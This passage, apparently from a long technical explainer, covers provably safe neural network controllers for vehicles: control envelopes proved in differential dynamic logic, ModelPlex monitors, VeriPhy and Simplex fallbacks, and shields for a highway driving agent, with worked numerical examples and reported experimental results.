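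Query access can't close this gap. If engineers prove the tree safe and then observe n drives in which the network always agrees with it, they can conclude that the network departs from the tree in at most about 3/n of drives. But those drives also contained no crashes, so the engineers could have put the same bound on the crash rate without extracting a tree.

Engineers who have the network's weights can compare it with the decision tree more thoroughly. Each path through the tree leads to one action and covers a simple range of observations, so a network verifier can check whether the network ever chooses a different action in that range. It will probably find disagreements near the edges of the range, where the tree switches actions a little earlier or later than the network. Engineers can allow either action there and check that the safety proof for the tree still holds.

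They can also avoid the comparison by installing the tree or program in place of the network. Any proof then applies to the controller that drives, although it still depends on the model of the traffic. The new controller also often runs much faster. Shi and colleagues cite control networks that take 4 to 50 times as long to run as linear rules.

A simple policy may not be able to do everything the network does. Shi and colleagues mention robots that could still stand up under linear controllers but might not walk as they did under neural networks. A larger tree can copy more of the network's behaviour but is harder to read and verify. The 2019 inductive synthesis method described earlier avoids some of this loss of ability by running the program and the network together.

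## Can safety be proved without knowing which controller will run?

Engineers can verify a rule that any controller has to follow, instead of verifying one particular controller. This rule, called a control envelope, specifies which actions are allowed in each state, and the proof shows that the system stays safe as long as every action obeys it. The proof doesn't refer to the controller's weights or code, so it applies to a neural network, a hand-written program or a sealed unit. Engineers then only need to ensure that the controller follows the rule.

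### Proving a rule for one car

Prebet and colleagues explain the idea with a deliberately simple car. It moves along a line, its position is p metres, and it must never reach zero. The controller sets the velocity v directly, with immediate effect, and makes a new decision at least every T seconds. The envelope allows any v for which

p + Tv > 0

If the car is at 2 metres and T is 0.5 seconds, the envelope allows every velocity above −4 metres per second. The car can stand still, drive away from zero at any speed, or approach zero at 3.9 metres per second. After half a second of that approach, the car is at 0.05 metres, and its next velocity has to be above −0.1 metres per second.

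The proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every round of deciding and moving. Here the invariant is T > 0 and p > 0. Suppose it holds when the controller picks v. After t seconds, where t is at most T, the car is at p + tv. If v is zero or positive, this is at least p. If v is negative, the car moves toward zero but never gets below p + Tv, which the envelope keeps positive. So p stays positive throughout the round, and the invariant still holds when the next round starts.

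The same argument covers every later round, so the proof holds for any length of time. Every round starts from the statement p > 0 rather than from the result of the previous calculation, so errors can't build up as they do in a reachability tool, which has to compute a new enclosure for each decision. The decisions don't have to come at regular intervals.

Prebet and colleagues write such claims in differential dynamic logic, a language for proofs about programs that control physical systems:

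```
T > 0 and p > 0  →
  [ ( v := *; ?(p + T*v > 0);
      t := 0; {p' = v, t' = 1 & t ≤ T} )* ]  p > 0
```

The step `v := *` picks any velocity, and the test after the question mark discards those the envelope forbids. The part in curly brackets moves the car at velocity v for at most T seconds. The final star repeats the whole loop any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, checks the proof. No algorithm can settle every question of this kind, as Fulton and Platzer explain in *Safe AI for CPS*, so people usually have to supply part of the proof, such as the invariant.

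An envelope that allowed only v = 0 would also be safe, but no controller could do anything useful with it. Engineers therefore want the envelope to allow as much as it safely can. *CESAR* (2023) presents an algorithm that takes an engineer's sketch, containing the possible actions and the equations of motion, and fills in the conditions under which each action is safe. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as a game between the controller and its environment, in which an envelope is a set of winning strategies.

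### Turning the envelope into a check

The proof covers an abstract controller that picks any allowed velocity. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe how to connect it to a real one. Their method, ModelPlex, turns the envelope into a formula about the values just before and just after a decision. For the simple car, with a plus sign marking the values after the decision, the formula is:

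p⁺ = p and p + Tv⁺ > 0 and t⁺ = 0

The controller must leave the position unchanged, choose an allowed velocity and reset the clock. At 2 metres, a new velocity of −3 passes because 2 − 1.5 is positive, but −5 fails because 2 − 2.5 is negative.

Checking the safety condition p > 0 while the car drives would detect the danger too late. When the controller chooses −5 at 2 metres, p is still positive, and by the time the check fails the car has crashed. Mitsch and Platzer make the same point about a water tank, where an alarm that sounds when the tank overflows comes too late. The ModelPlex formula detects the decision that would lead to the overflow.

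To derive the formula, ModelPlex starts from the statement that at least one run of the envelope leads from the old values to the new ones. It then simplifies this statement to ordinary arithmetic, in steps that the theorem prover checks. All the heavy computation happens in advance, so the car only has to insert numbers into the result. Some steps can make the formula stricter than the envelope, so it may reject a safe action, but it never accepts one that the envelope forbids.

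### Three uses of the same formula

One use is to check the controller's action and replace it with a fallback if the action fails the check. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) built a chain of tools that turns a proved model into a program that does this. The tools extend the proofs to the machine code and its arithmetic, which avoids the rounding problems described earlier. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a page about the project, the team tested the resulting code on a small ground robot and in a simulator. The proofs still depend on the physical world behaving as the model describes.

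A fallback action can be more drastic than necessary. Suppose a highway agent ranks FASTER first, IDLE second and SLOWER third, and the envelope forbids only FASTER. VeriPhy would brake. Justified Speculative Control, a method by Fulton and Platzer, instead removes the forbidden actions and lets the agent choose among the rest, so here the agent would choose IDLE. Engineers can apply the method during training as well as in operation.

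Both methods check one decision at a time while the car drives. VerSAILLE, presented in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024), checks every possible decision before the car is on the road. It uses a network verifier to search for a state that satisfies the invariant but where the network's action violates the ModelPlex formula. If no such state exists, the network always stays within the envelope, and the proof with no time limit applies to it.

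An invented network for the simple car outputs v = −3 × max(0, p − 1), with T = 0.5. At positions up to 1 metre the car stands still, which is safe. Beyond that, p + Tv equals 1.5 − 0.5p, which is positive only if p is below 3, so the verifier would report every position from 3 metres upwards as unsafe. At 4 metres, for example, the network outputs −9 metres per second and the car reaches zero in less than half a second. The verifier still checks single decisions, but its result applies to whole drives because the required property comes from the envelope. The invariant also keeps the verifier from reporting states such as p = −1, where the car has already crashed.

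Realistic envelopes are harder to check because they contain braking distances, which grow with the square of the speed, and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. NCubeV, a tool by Teuber and colleagues, replaces the curved conditions with linear approximations, passes the resulting problems to an ordinary network verifier, and then tests each counterexample region against the exact conditions. NCubeV is therefore sound and complete for networks made of linear pieces.

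The method was tested on networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, using an envelope from earlier research. There is one network, with 270 units, for each previous advisory. The exhaustive analysis covered only cases where the other aircraft flies level, and left out the advisory that reports no conflict. Under those conditions, it proved two of the eight networks safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six took 3.7 to 5.5 hours each and had 5,259 to 49,428 unsafe regions. In one of these regions, the network issues an instruction to descend quickly after an earlier one to climb, which leads to a near-collision six seconds later. A partial search of cases where the other aircraft climbs or descends also found counterexamples for the two networks proved safe in level flight.

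### The envelope for the highway

The highway study of Prebet and colleagues applies all three methods to a more realistic model. The model has a single lane with the agent's car and one other car, which may be ahead or behind. Each car has length L and a speed between 0 and V, and neither can reverse. The agent observes the road at least every T seconds, while the other car can change its acceleration at any moment. The other car may also brake at full force, but the agent's car is guaranteed only a weaker minimum braking force.

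When the agent is behind, the envelope compares where the two cars would stop. Suppose the other car starts braking as hard as it can now, while the agent carries out its chosen action for T seconds and then brakes with its guaranteed minimum force. The action is allowed if the agent would stop more than a car length behind the other car. This also has to hold if the agent brakes immediately, because otherwise a crash may already be unavoidable.

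The study proves the rule for any values of these quantities. For example, let L be 5 metres and T be one second, and let both cars accelerate and brake at 5 metres per second squared. The distances below are between the cars' positions, so they include one car length.

| Agent's speed | Speed of car ahead | SLOWER keeps the agent safe above | IDLE allowed above | FASTER allowed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
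| 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 5 m | 25 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 5 m | 35 m | 70 m |
| 30 m/s | 0 m/s | 95 m | 125 m | 160 m |

The agent in the earlier example, which starts braking 40 metres behind a stationary car, is therefore far too late. The limits also depend heavily on how hard each car is assumed to brake. If the agent can count on braking at only 3 metres per second squared while the car ahead can brake at 5, the limit in the top row rises from 5 metres to almost 32.

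When the agent is ahead, the other car could accelerate into it, so the fallback action is to speed up. The proof reuses the braking argument by taking the viewpoint of an observer moving at the top speed V. To this observer, both cars appear to move backwards, and a car that speeds up to V appears to brake to a stop.

KeYmaera X checked each of the study's eight proofs in under two minutes. One proof connects the envelope, which chooses an acceleration, to a network that outputs three numbers, the largest of which determines the action. This proof assumes that the surrounding software turns the action into the correct acceleration.

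### Two networks that failed

Prebet and colleagues trained a network with 256 units per layer that passed its simulated drives but failed their verification with NCubeV. Starting the simulator in the unsafe regions led to 538 crashes in normal traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop.

They then tested whether the formula could protect this network. Each figure below comes from 1,000 simulated drives that started in states where the agent could still avoid a crash. In the emergency test, the agent also had only its minimum braking force. Prebet and colleagues reported these results, where the reward is the score used in training:

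| | Network alone | With VeriPhy's fallback | With restricted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic: crashes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Normal traffic: average reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Emergency stops: crashes | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency stops: average reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |

The emergency test is harsh, but the envelope shows that the crashes were avoidable, and both methods avoided them all. In normal traffic, the fallback reduced the reward by about 5%, while restricting the choice did not measurably reduce it. The agent chose IDLE in 6.3% of its decisions with restricted choice, but never with VeriPhy's fallback.

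The VeriPhy version used in these runs was written in Python, without the verified translation to machine code, so the system was not fully verified. The guarantee comes from the proof, not from the incident-free drives, and it holds only where the simulator behaves like the model.

Prebet and colleagues also tried to train a network that would pass verification by itself. They started 80% of the training drives in states that satisfied the invariant, and gave a car a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop at each decision. They cut the network to two layers of 16 units to make it easier to verify. The new network had no crashes in 1,000 drives with emergency stops, although the agent's brakes worked at full force in this test.

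The smaller network still failed verification. The check allowed between two and five cars and assumed that each car ahead of the agent was slower than the next one in front. NCubeV found 11,059 unsafe regions in 1.9 hours. Simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops. Better training and a clean test record were therefore not enough to make the network obey the envelope everywhere. The results don't establish that the smaller network is worse than the larger one, because NCubeV had checked the larger one with only two cars.

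### Where the model and the simulator disagree

A few of those crashes seemed to contradict the proof. In 181 of the crashes in normal traffic and 40 of those with emergency stops, the car would have crashed even if it had braked. According to the proof, braking from these states is always safe.

The cause was the simulator's use of Euler's method, which divides time into short steps and treats speed as constant during each step. A car braking from 20 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. With ten steps per second, Euler's method gives 41 metres, because each step uses the speed at its start, before braking has reduced it. A car that should stop half a metre short of a stationary one therefore hits it. With 100 steps per second, the error shrinks to 10 centimetres. When Prebet and colleagues used smaller steps, the false crashes disappeared, but almost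 all the crashes caused by the network itself remained.

This was one of several differences they found between the written specification and the simulator. Some only limit the simulator to part of the behaviour the model allows. The other cars rarely brake hard because they follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which was designed to study congestion. The agent's brakes always work at full force, and the starting situations seem to cover only a small part of those the specification allows. The proof still applies to such a simulator because the model includes everything that happens in it. But a network trained there never learns to handle the situations the simulator leaves out.

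Other differences let the simulator do things that the model rules out, so the proof no longer applies. Besides the Euler errors, the simulator occasionally produces speeds below 0 or above V. The most serious difference is that the supplied agents' actions only change a target speed, so FASTER can make the car brake if the target is still below the current speed.

SLOWER has the opposite fault and can leave the car speeding up, which would be worse for a fallback. Suppose one of the supplied agents comes too close to the car ahead while its target speed is far above its current speed. A monitor based on the specification would reject FASTER and issue SLOWER, but the car would still speed up. The proof and the monitor's arithmetic would still be correct, because both are about a car that slows down when it receives that command.

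Such faults can have ordinary causes. Prebet and colleagues warn that the simulator takes the acceleration range as two numbers, a minimum and a maximum. If someone enters the list −5, 0, 5 instead, the simulator reports no error but spreads the available actions between −5 and 0, so the car cannot accelerate.

When a model and a simulator disagree, either could be wrong. Prebet and colleagues followed the model because the case study came with a written specification, and they changed the simulator's settings to match. They could also have built a new model in which the actions change a target speed. They admit that other projects may have no specification to show which is right. They conclude that this simulator, as it stands, is not a reliable basis for training safe driving agents. That seems justified, since both of their networks passed its tests and failed verification.

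Even if the model and the simulator agreed, both could be wrong about a real road. Suppose the agent drives at 30 metres per second, 100 metres behind a stationary car. The envelope assumes that SLOWER brakes at 5 metres per second squared, which would stop the agent in time. If the road is icy and the agent slows at only 3 metres per second squared, it hits the stationary car at about 18 metres per second (65 kilometres per hour), even though it obeyed the envelope and braked immediately.

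### Monitoring the environment

ModelPlex can also produce what Mitsch and Platzer call a model monitor, a formula that checks the environment by testing whether the change between two successive observations fits the model. For the simple car, the new position should equal the old one plus velocity times elapsed time, and no more than T seconds should have passed. If the car was at 2 metres and moved at −3 metres per second for 0.4 seconds, it should now be at 0.8 metres. A reading of 0.5 metres means that something outside the model has happened. In practice, the monitor needs some tolerance because no model is exact.

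On the icy road, the car's speed should fall from 30 to 25 metres per second in the first second of braking, but it falls only to 27. The model monitor detects this, but the car is already braking as hard as it can. To prevent the crash, engineers have to allow for the difference beforehand. Mitsch and Platzer propose a prediction monitor, which approves an action only if it stays safe under every deviation up to a stated size. If the simple car's true velocity may differ from the chosen one by up to 1 metre per second, the limit on the chosen velocity at 2 metres changes from −4 to −3 metres per second. The deviation must be bounded, because no fallback action is certain to work if the real system can differ from the model by any amount.

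A model monitor also can't detect every error. If a sensor always overstates the gap by 30 metres, the readings still change exactly as the equations predict, so the monitor reports nothing. Fulton and Platzer note that researchers still don't know how to specify formally what it means for perception to be correct.

Once the model has failed, ModelPlex switches to the fallback action. Justified Speculative Control instead lifts its restrictions and lets the agent choose freely, because the actions listed as safe are no longer proved safe. An agent that has learned to handle such situations could do better than a rule based on a false model. In a refined version, the agent earns a reward for reducing the difference between the model's predictions and the sensor readings. In experiments, this quickly brought the agent back to states that the model covers, though it is not guaranteed to do so.

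For the highway agent, the simulator differed from the model so often that a full model monitor would have switched off the restrictions in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore replaced it with a simpler test, which checks only whether the current state satisfies the invariant, and widened its speed limits to tolerate the simulator's impossible speeds. The restricted-choice column in the table above comes from this relaxed version. It worked well, but the proof did not apply to much of the driving, as the full monitor would have detected.

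Fulton and Platzer instead start with several models and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. As the controller drives, it discards every model that its observations contradict. With one model for a dry road and one for an icy road, the agent in the example would have to stay more than 155 metres behind the stationary car. After slowing down by 5 metres per second in one second, it could discard the icy model and use the dry road's limit, which is 67.5 metres at its new speed of 25 metres per second. The guarantee requires one of the models to be accurate throughout, so it would fail if the agent later reached a patch of ice.

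A monitor could also give a warning before any rule is broken. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch suggests measuring how far each decision is from violating the ModelPlex formula and comparing these margins in training and in operation. If an agent usually kept 20 metres more than the required distance in the simulator but keeps only 5 metres more on the road, the two environments probably differ in some way that matters for safety. He lists this as an open research problem.

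## How does a run-time check stop an unsafe action, and at what cost?

When a check such as the ModelPlex formula rejects an action, another component has to respond before the action takes effect. It can hand control to a simpler controller for a while, or change only the rejected action and leave the learned controller in charge. Both methods work only if the check rejects the action early enough for a different one to keep the system safe.

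### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture combines a learned controller, a simple fallback controller, and a monitor that decides which of the two is in control. Engineers originally used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, as Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. The monitor has to keep the system in states from which the fallback can still recover.

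Nesti and colleagues used a small neural network to balance a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. A monitor combines the angles of the arm and pendulum and their rates of change into one number, which is 0 when the pendulum is still and upright. While the number is below 1, a fallback controller should be able to steady the pendulum. The fallback takes over when the number reaches 1, and the network gets control back only when the number has dropped to 0.1. After a hard push in one experiment, the network was driving the pendulum towards a fall. The monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the pendulum, and the network then resumed control.

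This monitor tests only the current state, so a very bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the next test. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing safety requires testing the predicted next state. They left the prediction out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the region was cautious, and they never saw the problem occur.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, predict the next state and use several fallback controllers. Their robot has to stay within a metre of its path. Whether a fallback can bring it back depends on how sharply the path bends, so they computed a separate region of recoverable states for each range of bends in advance. During operation, the monitor determines which bends the robot could meet while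 recovering and checks that the predicted state lies in the regions for all of them. The learned controller stays in control as long as at least one fallback passes this test. A single region covering every possible bend would be smaller, so the fallback would take over more often.

### Correcting single actions

A shield can replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it, as VeriPhy does. This is called post-shielding. In pre-shielding, which Justified Speculative Control uses, the shield removes unsafe actions from the agent's options before it chooses. Koenighofer and colleagues note that pre-shielding is simple to add to deep Q-learning, which has versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. Post-shielding works with almost any controller, but the replacement action may be worse than the agent's own second choice.

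If the action is a continuous quantity, such as an acceleration, a safety filter can compute the allowed value closest to the agent's choice. If the agent chooses 3 metres per second squared and the limit is 1.2, the filter outputs 1.2. Jäger and colleagues warn that for complicated systems this calculation may be too slow or find no solution.

Blending mixes the commands of the learned controller and the fallback, giving the fallback more weight as danger grows. This makes the handover smoother, but mixing two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. If the learned controller steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, an equal mixture can send the vehicle straight into it.

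### Why a shield has to look ahead

An action can be harmless now and still leave no safe action at the next decision. In this invented example, a car approaches the end of a queue on a road divided into 10-metre cells. Its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per second. Each second, the agent picks SLOWER, IDLE or FASTER, which changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1 within those limits. The car moves forward at its new speed, and then the queue either stays still or moves forward one cell. The car crashes if it reaches the queue.

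Suppose the car is six cells from the queue at speed 2. FASTER leaves it three cells away at speed 3, so a check that looks only one second ahead would approve FASTER. But if the queue stays still, both IDLE and FASTER cause a crash in the next second. SLOWER leaves the car one cell away at speed 2, and if the queue stays still again, the car cannot stop in time.

A program can find these traps by treating the problem as a game against the queue and working backwards from the crashes. It first marks every state in which the car will crash in the next second whatever the agent does. These are speed 2 at one cell, and speed 3 at one or two cells. It then marks the states from which the queue can force the car into a marked state, which adds speed 3 at three cells. Another pass finds nothing new, so the program stops. The shield allows only actions that lead to an unmarked state whatever the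 queue does:

| Speed | SLOWER allowed from | IDLE allowed from | FASTER allowed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 cell | 2 cells | 4 cells |
| 2 | 2 cells | 4 cells | 7 cells |
| 3 | 4 cells | 7 cells | 7 cells |

Every action the shield allows leads to a state that also has an allowed action, so the controller always has an allowed action to take, provided the real queue behaves like the modelled one.

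The time to compute such a table grows in proportion to the size of the model. Koenighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle billions of states, partly by leaving out everything that doesn't affect safety. That is far fewer than the 10²⁰ cases counted earlier for five cars in a single lane.

A shield can avoid the full table by analysing only the states that the agent could reach in the next few steps, while the agent is operating. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) points out that one such method has no guaranteed limit on its computing time. This method therefore suits agents that can stop and wait for an answer, unlike a car on a highway.

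### Allowing a small risk

In the game, the queue always does the worst thing possible. Suppose instead that it moves up 90% of the time. If the agent picks FASTER at six cells and then brakes, the car crashes only if the queue stays still twice in a row, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. A probabilistic shield computes this crash probability for every action, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, and blocks the action if it is above a chosen limit. The shield would allow FASTER here with a limit of 5% but block it with a limit of 0.5%.

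The total risk can be much higher than the limit. In an example from Koenighofer and colleagues, the agent makes four decisions, each between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. The specification allows a 10% risk over all four steps. The shield checks each action as if the agent will choose only safe actions afterwards, so it approves the risky action every time. An agent that takes the risky action all four times has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, chance of disaster. A shield could keep track of the risks already taken, but such shields are hard to compute and tend to be too cautious.

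Forbidding all risk can also reduce performance. Koenighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages between buildings in gusty wind. Without a shield, it learned the shortest and narrowest route. With a risk limit of 3% or 5%, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls. With a limit of zero, it took a long detour and earned a lower reward.

### Two shields for the highway agent

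Bombarda and colleagues built a shield for the highway agents with Asmeta, a set of tools for modelling systems as state machines. Their main rule replaces the agent's action with SLOWER if the gap to the car ahead is no larger than a safety distance. The distance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of safe driving:

```
d = max(0, v*r + a*r²/2 + (v + a*r)²/(2*b) - f²/(2*c))
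```

Here v is the agent's speed, f is the speed of the car ahead, and r is the response time. The agent can accelerate at up to a and brake at b, and the car ahead can brake at up to c. The first two terms are the distance the agent covers if it accelerates fully during the response time. The third is the distance it then needs to stop, and the last is the stopping distance of the car ahead.

Suppose the agent drives at 30 metres per second behind a car travelling at 20, the response time is one second, and a, b and c are all 5 metres per second squared. The distance is 30 + 2.5 + 35²/10 − 20²/10 = 30 + 2.5 + 122.5 − 40 = 115 metres.

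The formula assumes the agent will take the worst action until the next decision. With these values, it gives the same limit as Prebet and colleagues' envelope for FASTER, apart from the car length included in their distances. But the envelope would allow IDLE at gaps of 80 metres or more. So at 100 metres, the Asmeta shield brakes even if the agent has chosen IDLE, which is safe at that distance.

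Bombarda and colleagues verified the rules with a model checker before using them. They proved, for example, that the output is SLOWER whenever the gap is at or below the safety distance. These proofs show that the rules are applied correctly, but not that the car never crashes. The formula assumes that SLOWER brakes the car, which is not always true for the supplied agents.

The tests compared several versions of the shield. The strictest computes one fixed distance, assuming that the agent is at top speed and the car ahead is stationary. Another adds a rule that chooses FASTER when the gap is well above the safety distance, for example 70% above it. The version for three lanes also moves the car to the right when that lane is free. These are results from 100-second runs with one decision per second:

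| Road and agent | Shield | Crashes in 50 runs | Average distance | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lane, base | none | 0 | 0.97 km | – |
| | strictest | 0 | 0.08 km | 15% |
| | safety distance | 0 | 0.89 km | 21% |
| | with FASTER rule | 0 | 1.44 km | 40% |
| One lane, adversarial | none | 50 | 0.08 km | – |
| | safety distance | 0 | 1.47 km | 51% |
| Three lanes, base | none | 4 | 1.97 km | – |
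| | all rules | 0 | 2.01 km | 49% |
| Three lanes, adversarial | none | 50 | 0.35 km | – |
| | all rules | 1 | 1.97 km | 50% |

Across all the tests, including those with two decisions per second, the agents crashed 210 times in 400 runs without a shield and once in 800 runs with one. The shield was clearly effective, but the distances matter too. Under the strictest rule, the base agent dropped so far behind that it could no longer detect a car ahead. The shield was then inactive, and the agent slowed to a stop by itself. It avoided crashing in all 50 runs by standing still most of the time, which would be dangerous on a real highway.

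The adversarial agent, which was trained to crash, travelled further than the base agent under the safety-distance rule. It always tried to speed up, so the shield only had to brake. A shielded car's performance is therefore weak evidence of how safe its agent is.

The Asmeta shield added at most about 6 seconds of computing to a run of 200 decisions, or about 30 milliseconds per decision on average. That is short compared with the half second between decisions, but a real car would need a limit on the slowest decision.

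FOMAAD's shield tests the agent's own choices instead of applying a fixed correction. It takes the agent's ranked list of actions and uses a model checker to search for a way the first action could break the safety rule. If the checker finds a violation, the shield tests the next action, continuing until one passes. The search finishes quickly because it starts from the current situation and covers only the time until the next check.

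The rule requires a time to collision of at least two seconds with every other vehicle. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. For a car at 30 metres per second behind one at 20, the rule requires a gap of only 20 metres, compared with 115 under the RSS formula. The smaller gap allows faster traffic but gives less protection. Suppose the gap is 30 metres, so the time to collision is three seconds, and both cars then brake equally hard. The gap keeps closing at 10 metres per second, and they collide after three seconds. If both cars are travelling at the same speed, the time to collision is undefined, so the rule sets no minimum gap. Looking ahead helps only if the model allows the other car to brake and the search extends far enough to reach the collision.

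FOMAAD tested its shield on one-lane and three-lane roads and reports that it effectively prevented collisions with minimal loss of driving efficiency. It gives no figures, so there is too little detail to rank the two shields by distance, interventions or computing time. FOMAAD's method should replace fewer safe actions, because it changes an action only after finding a way that action could break the rule.

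### Running the shield only where it is needed

Checking every decision can be slow. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 agents to reach a target in a simple two-dimensional world without hitting obstacles. The five best had no collisions in 100 trials, but a verifier found unsafe decisions in all five. In further tests, a shield prevented every collision. It changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, but computation took 31 to 40 times as long.

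Corsi and colleagues therefore switch the shield off wherever they have proved that the network is safe. A fast sampling program first divides the possible observations into regions that look safe and regions that don't. The network verifier Marabou then checks the regions that look safe, and any region with a counterexample is reclassified as unsafe. A final step merges the unsafe regions, about 60,000 on average, into fewer regions that are quick to search. The merged regions include some safe observations, so the shield sometimes runs when it isn't needed, which is harmless.

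Marabou took about two hours per network, but it has to run only once for each. The shield then ran for 29% to 45% of decisions, and the computation took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield. This is a large reduction, but still a heavy slowdown. On a second task, robot navigation, the slowdown fell from 4.4–4.8 times to 1.5–3.6 times. Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou step there, so those results have only a probabilistic guarantee. In one case the shield ran for 1.3% of decisions, but the computation still took 1.6 times as long, probably because the program also has to check whether each observation is in an unsafe region.

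### Braking when there is no danger

A cautious check can also stop a car unnecessarily. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Synergistic Simplex*. They started from an existing design in which a laser-based detector stops the car if the network has missed an obstacle. When the network missed an obstacle in the car's own lane, the car crashed in all ten simulated runs without the detector and in none with it. When the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger, the detector still stopped the car in nine runs out of ten.

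Bansal and colleagues then let the safety component use the network's estimate of where the lanes are. With this change, the car only eased off the accelerator for an obstacle in the next lane, and it completed seven of ten runs.

Engineers normally keep unverified outputs out of a safety component. Bansal and colleagues make an exception for lane detection because it works independently of obstacle detection, and because a car that can't find its lane is in danger anyway. They would not allow an output that the network relies on to detect obstacles, since one fault could then disable both detectors. Their design is riskier than the old one if lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Its guarantee assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors.

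### Late answers, hidden cars and repeated switching

A monitor must also handle a learned controller that doesn't respond in time. Nesti and colleagues run the network and the safety software in separate compartments of the same computer. The monitor checks whether a new command has arrived from the network, and a missed deadline can trigger the fallback. This protection is useful because the pendulum needs a command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured responses took 3.98. The monitor has to be fast too. Jäger and colleagues' monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, which is less than a tenth of the time between commands in their system.

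The only crash with the Asmeta shield happened because the agent observed the car ahead in its lane too late. The agent can observe only four cars, which may all be in other lanes. In this run, the car ahead appeared in the observations only when the agent overtook a car in another lane, which left too little time to brake. Bombarda and colleagues repeated the test with two decisions per second and had no crashes in 100 runs. That is encouraging, but if the crash rate were still one in 50, 100 runs would have a 13% chance of producing no crashes.

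A more cautious shield could assume a stationary car is just beyond what the agent can see. With the accelerations and response time used earlier, the RSS distance to a stationary car exceeds the agent's 200-metre range at speeds above about 35 metres per second, so the shield would have to keep the agent's car below that speed. In heavy traffic the fourth car may be only 60 metres away, so the limit would be much lower.

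A car near the limit can also switch back and forth. In the one-lane tests of the adversarial agent with the safety-distance rule, the shield replaced 51 of 100 decisions in every run, and 101 of 200 at the higher rate. The agent always tries to speed up, so the car was probably alternating between FASTER and SLOWER. This is uncomfortable for passengers, and Jäger and colleagues warn that rapid switching also wears out motors. The usual remedy is two thresholds, as with the pendulum's 1 and 0.1. A highway shield could start braking at the safety distance and return control only when the gap is 20% larger. This would make the ride smoother, but the agent would be in control less often.

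### When no action is safe

In the queue example, a car at speed 3 and three cells from the queue has no allowed action. If the model is correct, a shield that starts in a safe state keeps the car out of this state, but a real car could end up in it if another driver cuts in. For such cases, Koenighofer and colleagues suggest either a fixed response, such as braking or landing, or the action with the lowest risk. Here the lowest-risk action is SLOWER, because it leads to a crash only if the queue stays still, while IDLE and FASTER always do.

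In two cells, all three actions lead to a crash, so a shield that compares only crash probabilities cannot rank them. SLOWER is still the best choice because the car hits the queue at a lower speed. Engineers therefore need to specify how bad each failure is, as well as which states count as failures.

If even the starting state has no safe action, no shield can meet the requirement, so the engineers have to relax it. For example, they could require the agent to avoid crashes only when other drivers follow the traffic rules.

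### Checking a whole plan or program

When an agent proposes several actions at once, the verifier has to check each step and also whether the final state is recoverable. Suppose the car is again six cells from the queue at speed 2, and the agent proposes IDLE followed by FASTER. If the queue stays still, the car ends one cell away at speed 3. It hasn't crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid a crash. IDLE, SLOWER, SLOWER passes, because the car ends at a standstill at least three cells from the queue.

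A plan also gives the verifier more time, because it can check the next plan while the car carries out the current one. If the verifier doesn't finish in time, the car can complete its current plan and stay stopped at the end. Jäger and colleagues mention designs that check whole command sequences at run time and use a stored safe sequence if the check doesn't finish in time.

The agent can also replan when its plan fails the safety check. In Bansal and colleagues' design, the safety component sends the planner the constraints its plan broke, such as the position of a missed obstacle, and requests a new plan. The car brakes only if the new plan fails too. In simulations with an undetected obstacle in the car's lane, replanning let the car finish its route in 29 of 39 runs, typically by changing lanes early. In a different simulator, where the planner couldn't accept such constraints, the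 car stopped safely in all ten runs but never finished. Replanning works only if the planner produces a new plan before the car has to brake.

A fixed plan can't react to events, so it has to be safe whatever the queue does. A program can react because it contains conditions. The agent might propose this one:

```
if distance <= 4: return SLOWER
else:             return IDLE
```

A verifier can compare the program with the shield's table. The program is safe at speed 2, because it returns IDLE only at five or more cells and the table allows IDLE at four or more. It is unsafe at speed 3, because it returns IDLE at five and six cells, where the table allows only SLOWER. The verifier can send this counterexample to the agent, which can change the 4 in the program to a 6. The new program is safe at every speed from any state in which a crash is still avoidable.

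The program's text determines its behaviour, as with the hand-written braking rule, so the methods for verifying conventional software apply again, even if the agent that wrote the program is a neural network. But each new program needs its own proof, and the car must not run any program that the verifier can't check in time. Engineers can make the proofs easier by restricting the agent to a simple language, such as one without unlimited loops. If the program calls the network to make a decision while it runs, that decision still needs a shield.

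## Does the guarantee hold when the controller is retrained, replaced or still learning?

If engineers retrain the highway agent on new traffic, its weights change, and any proof about the old network no longer applies to the controller. The new network may well have the same property, but someone has to show that it does.

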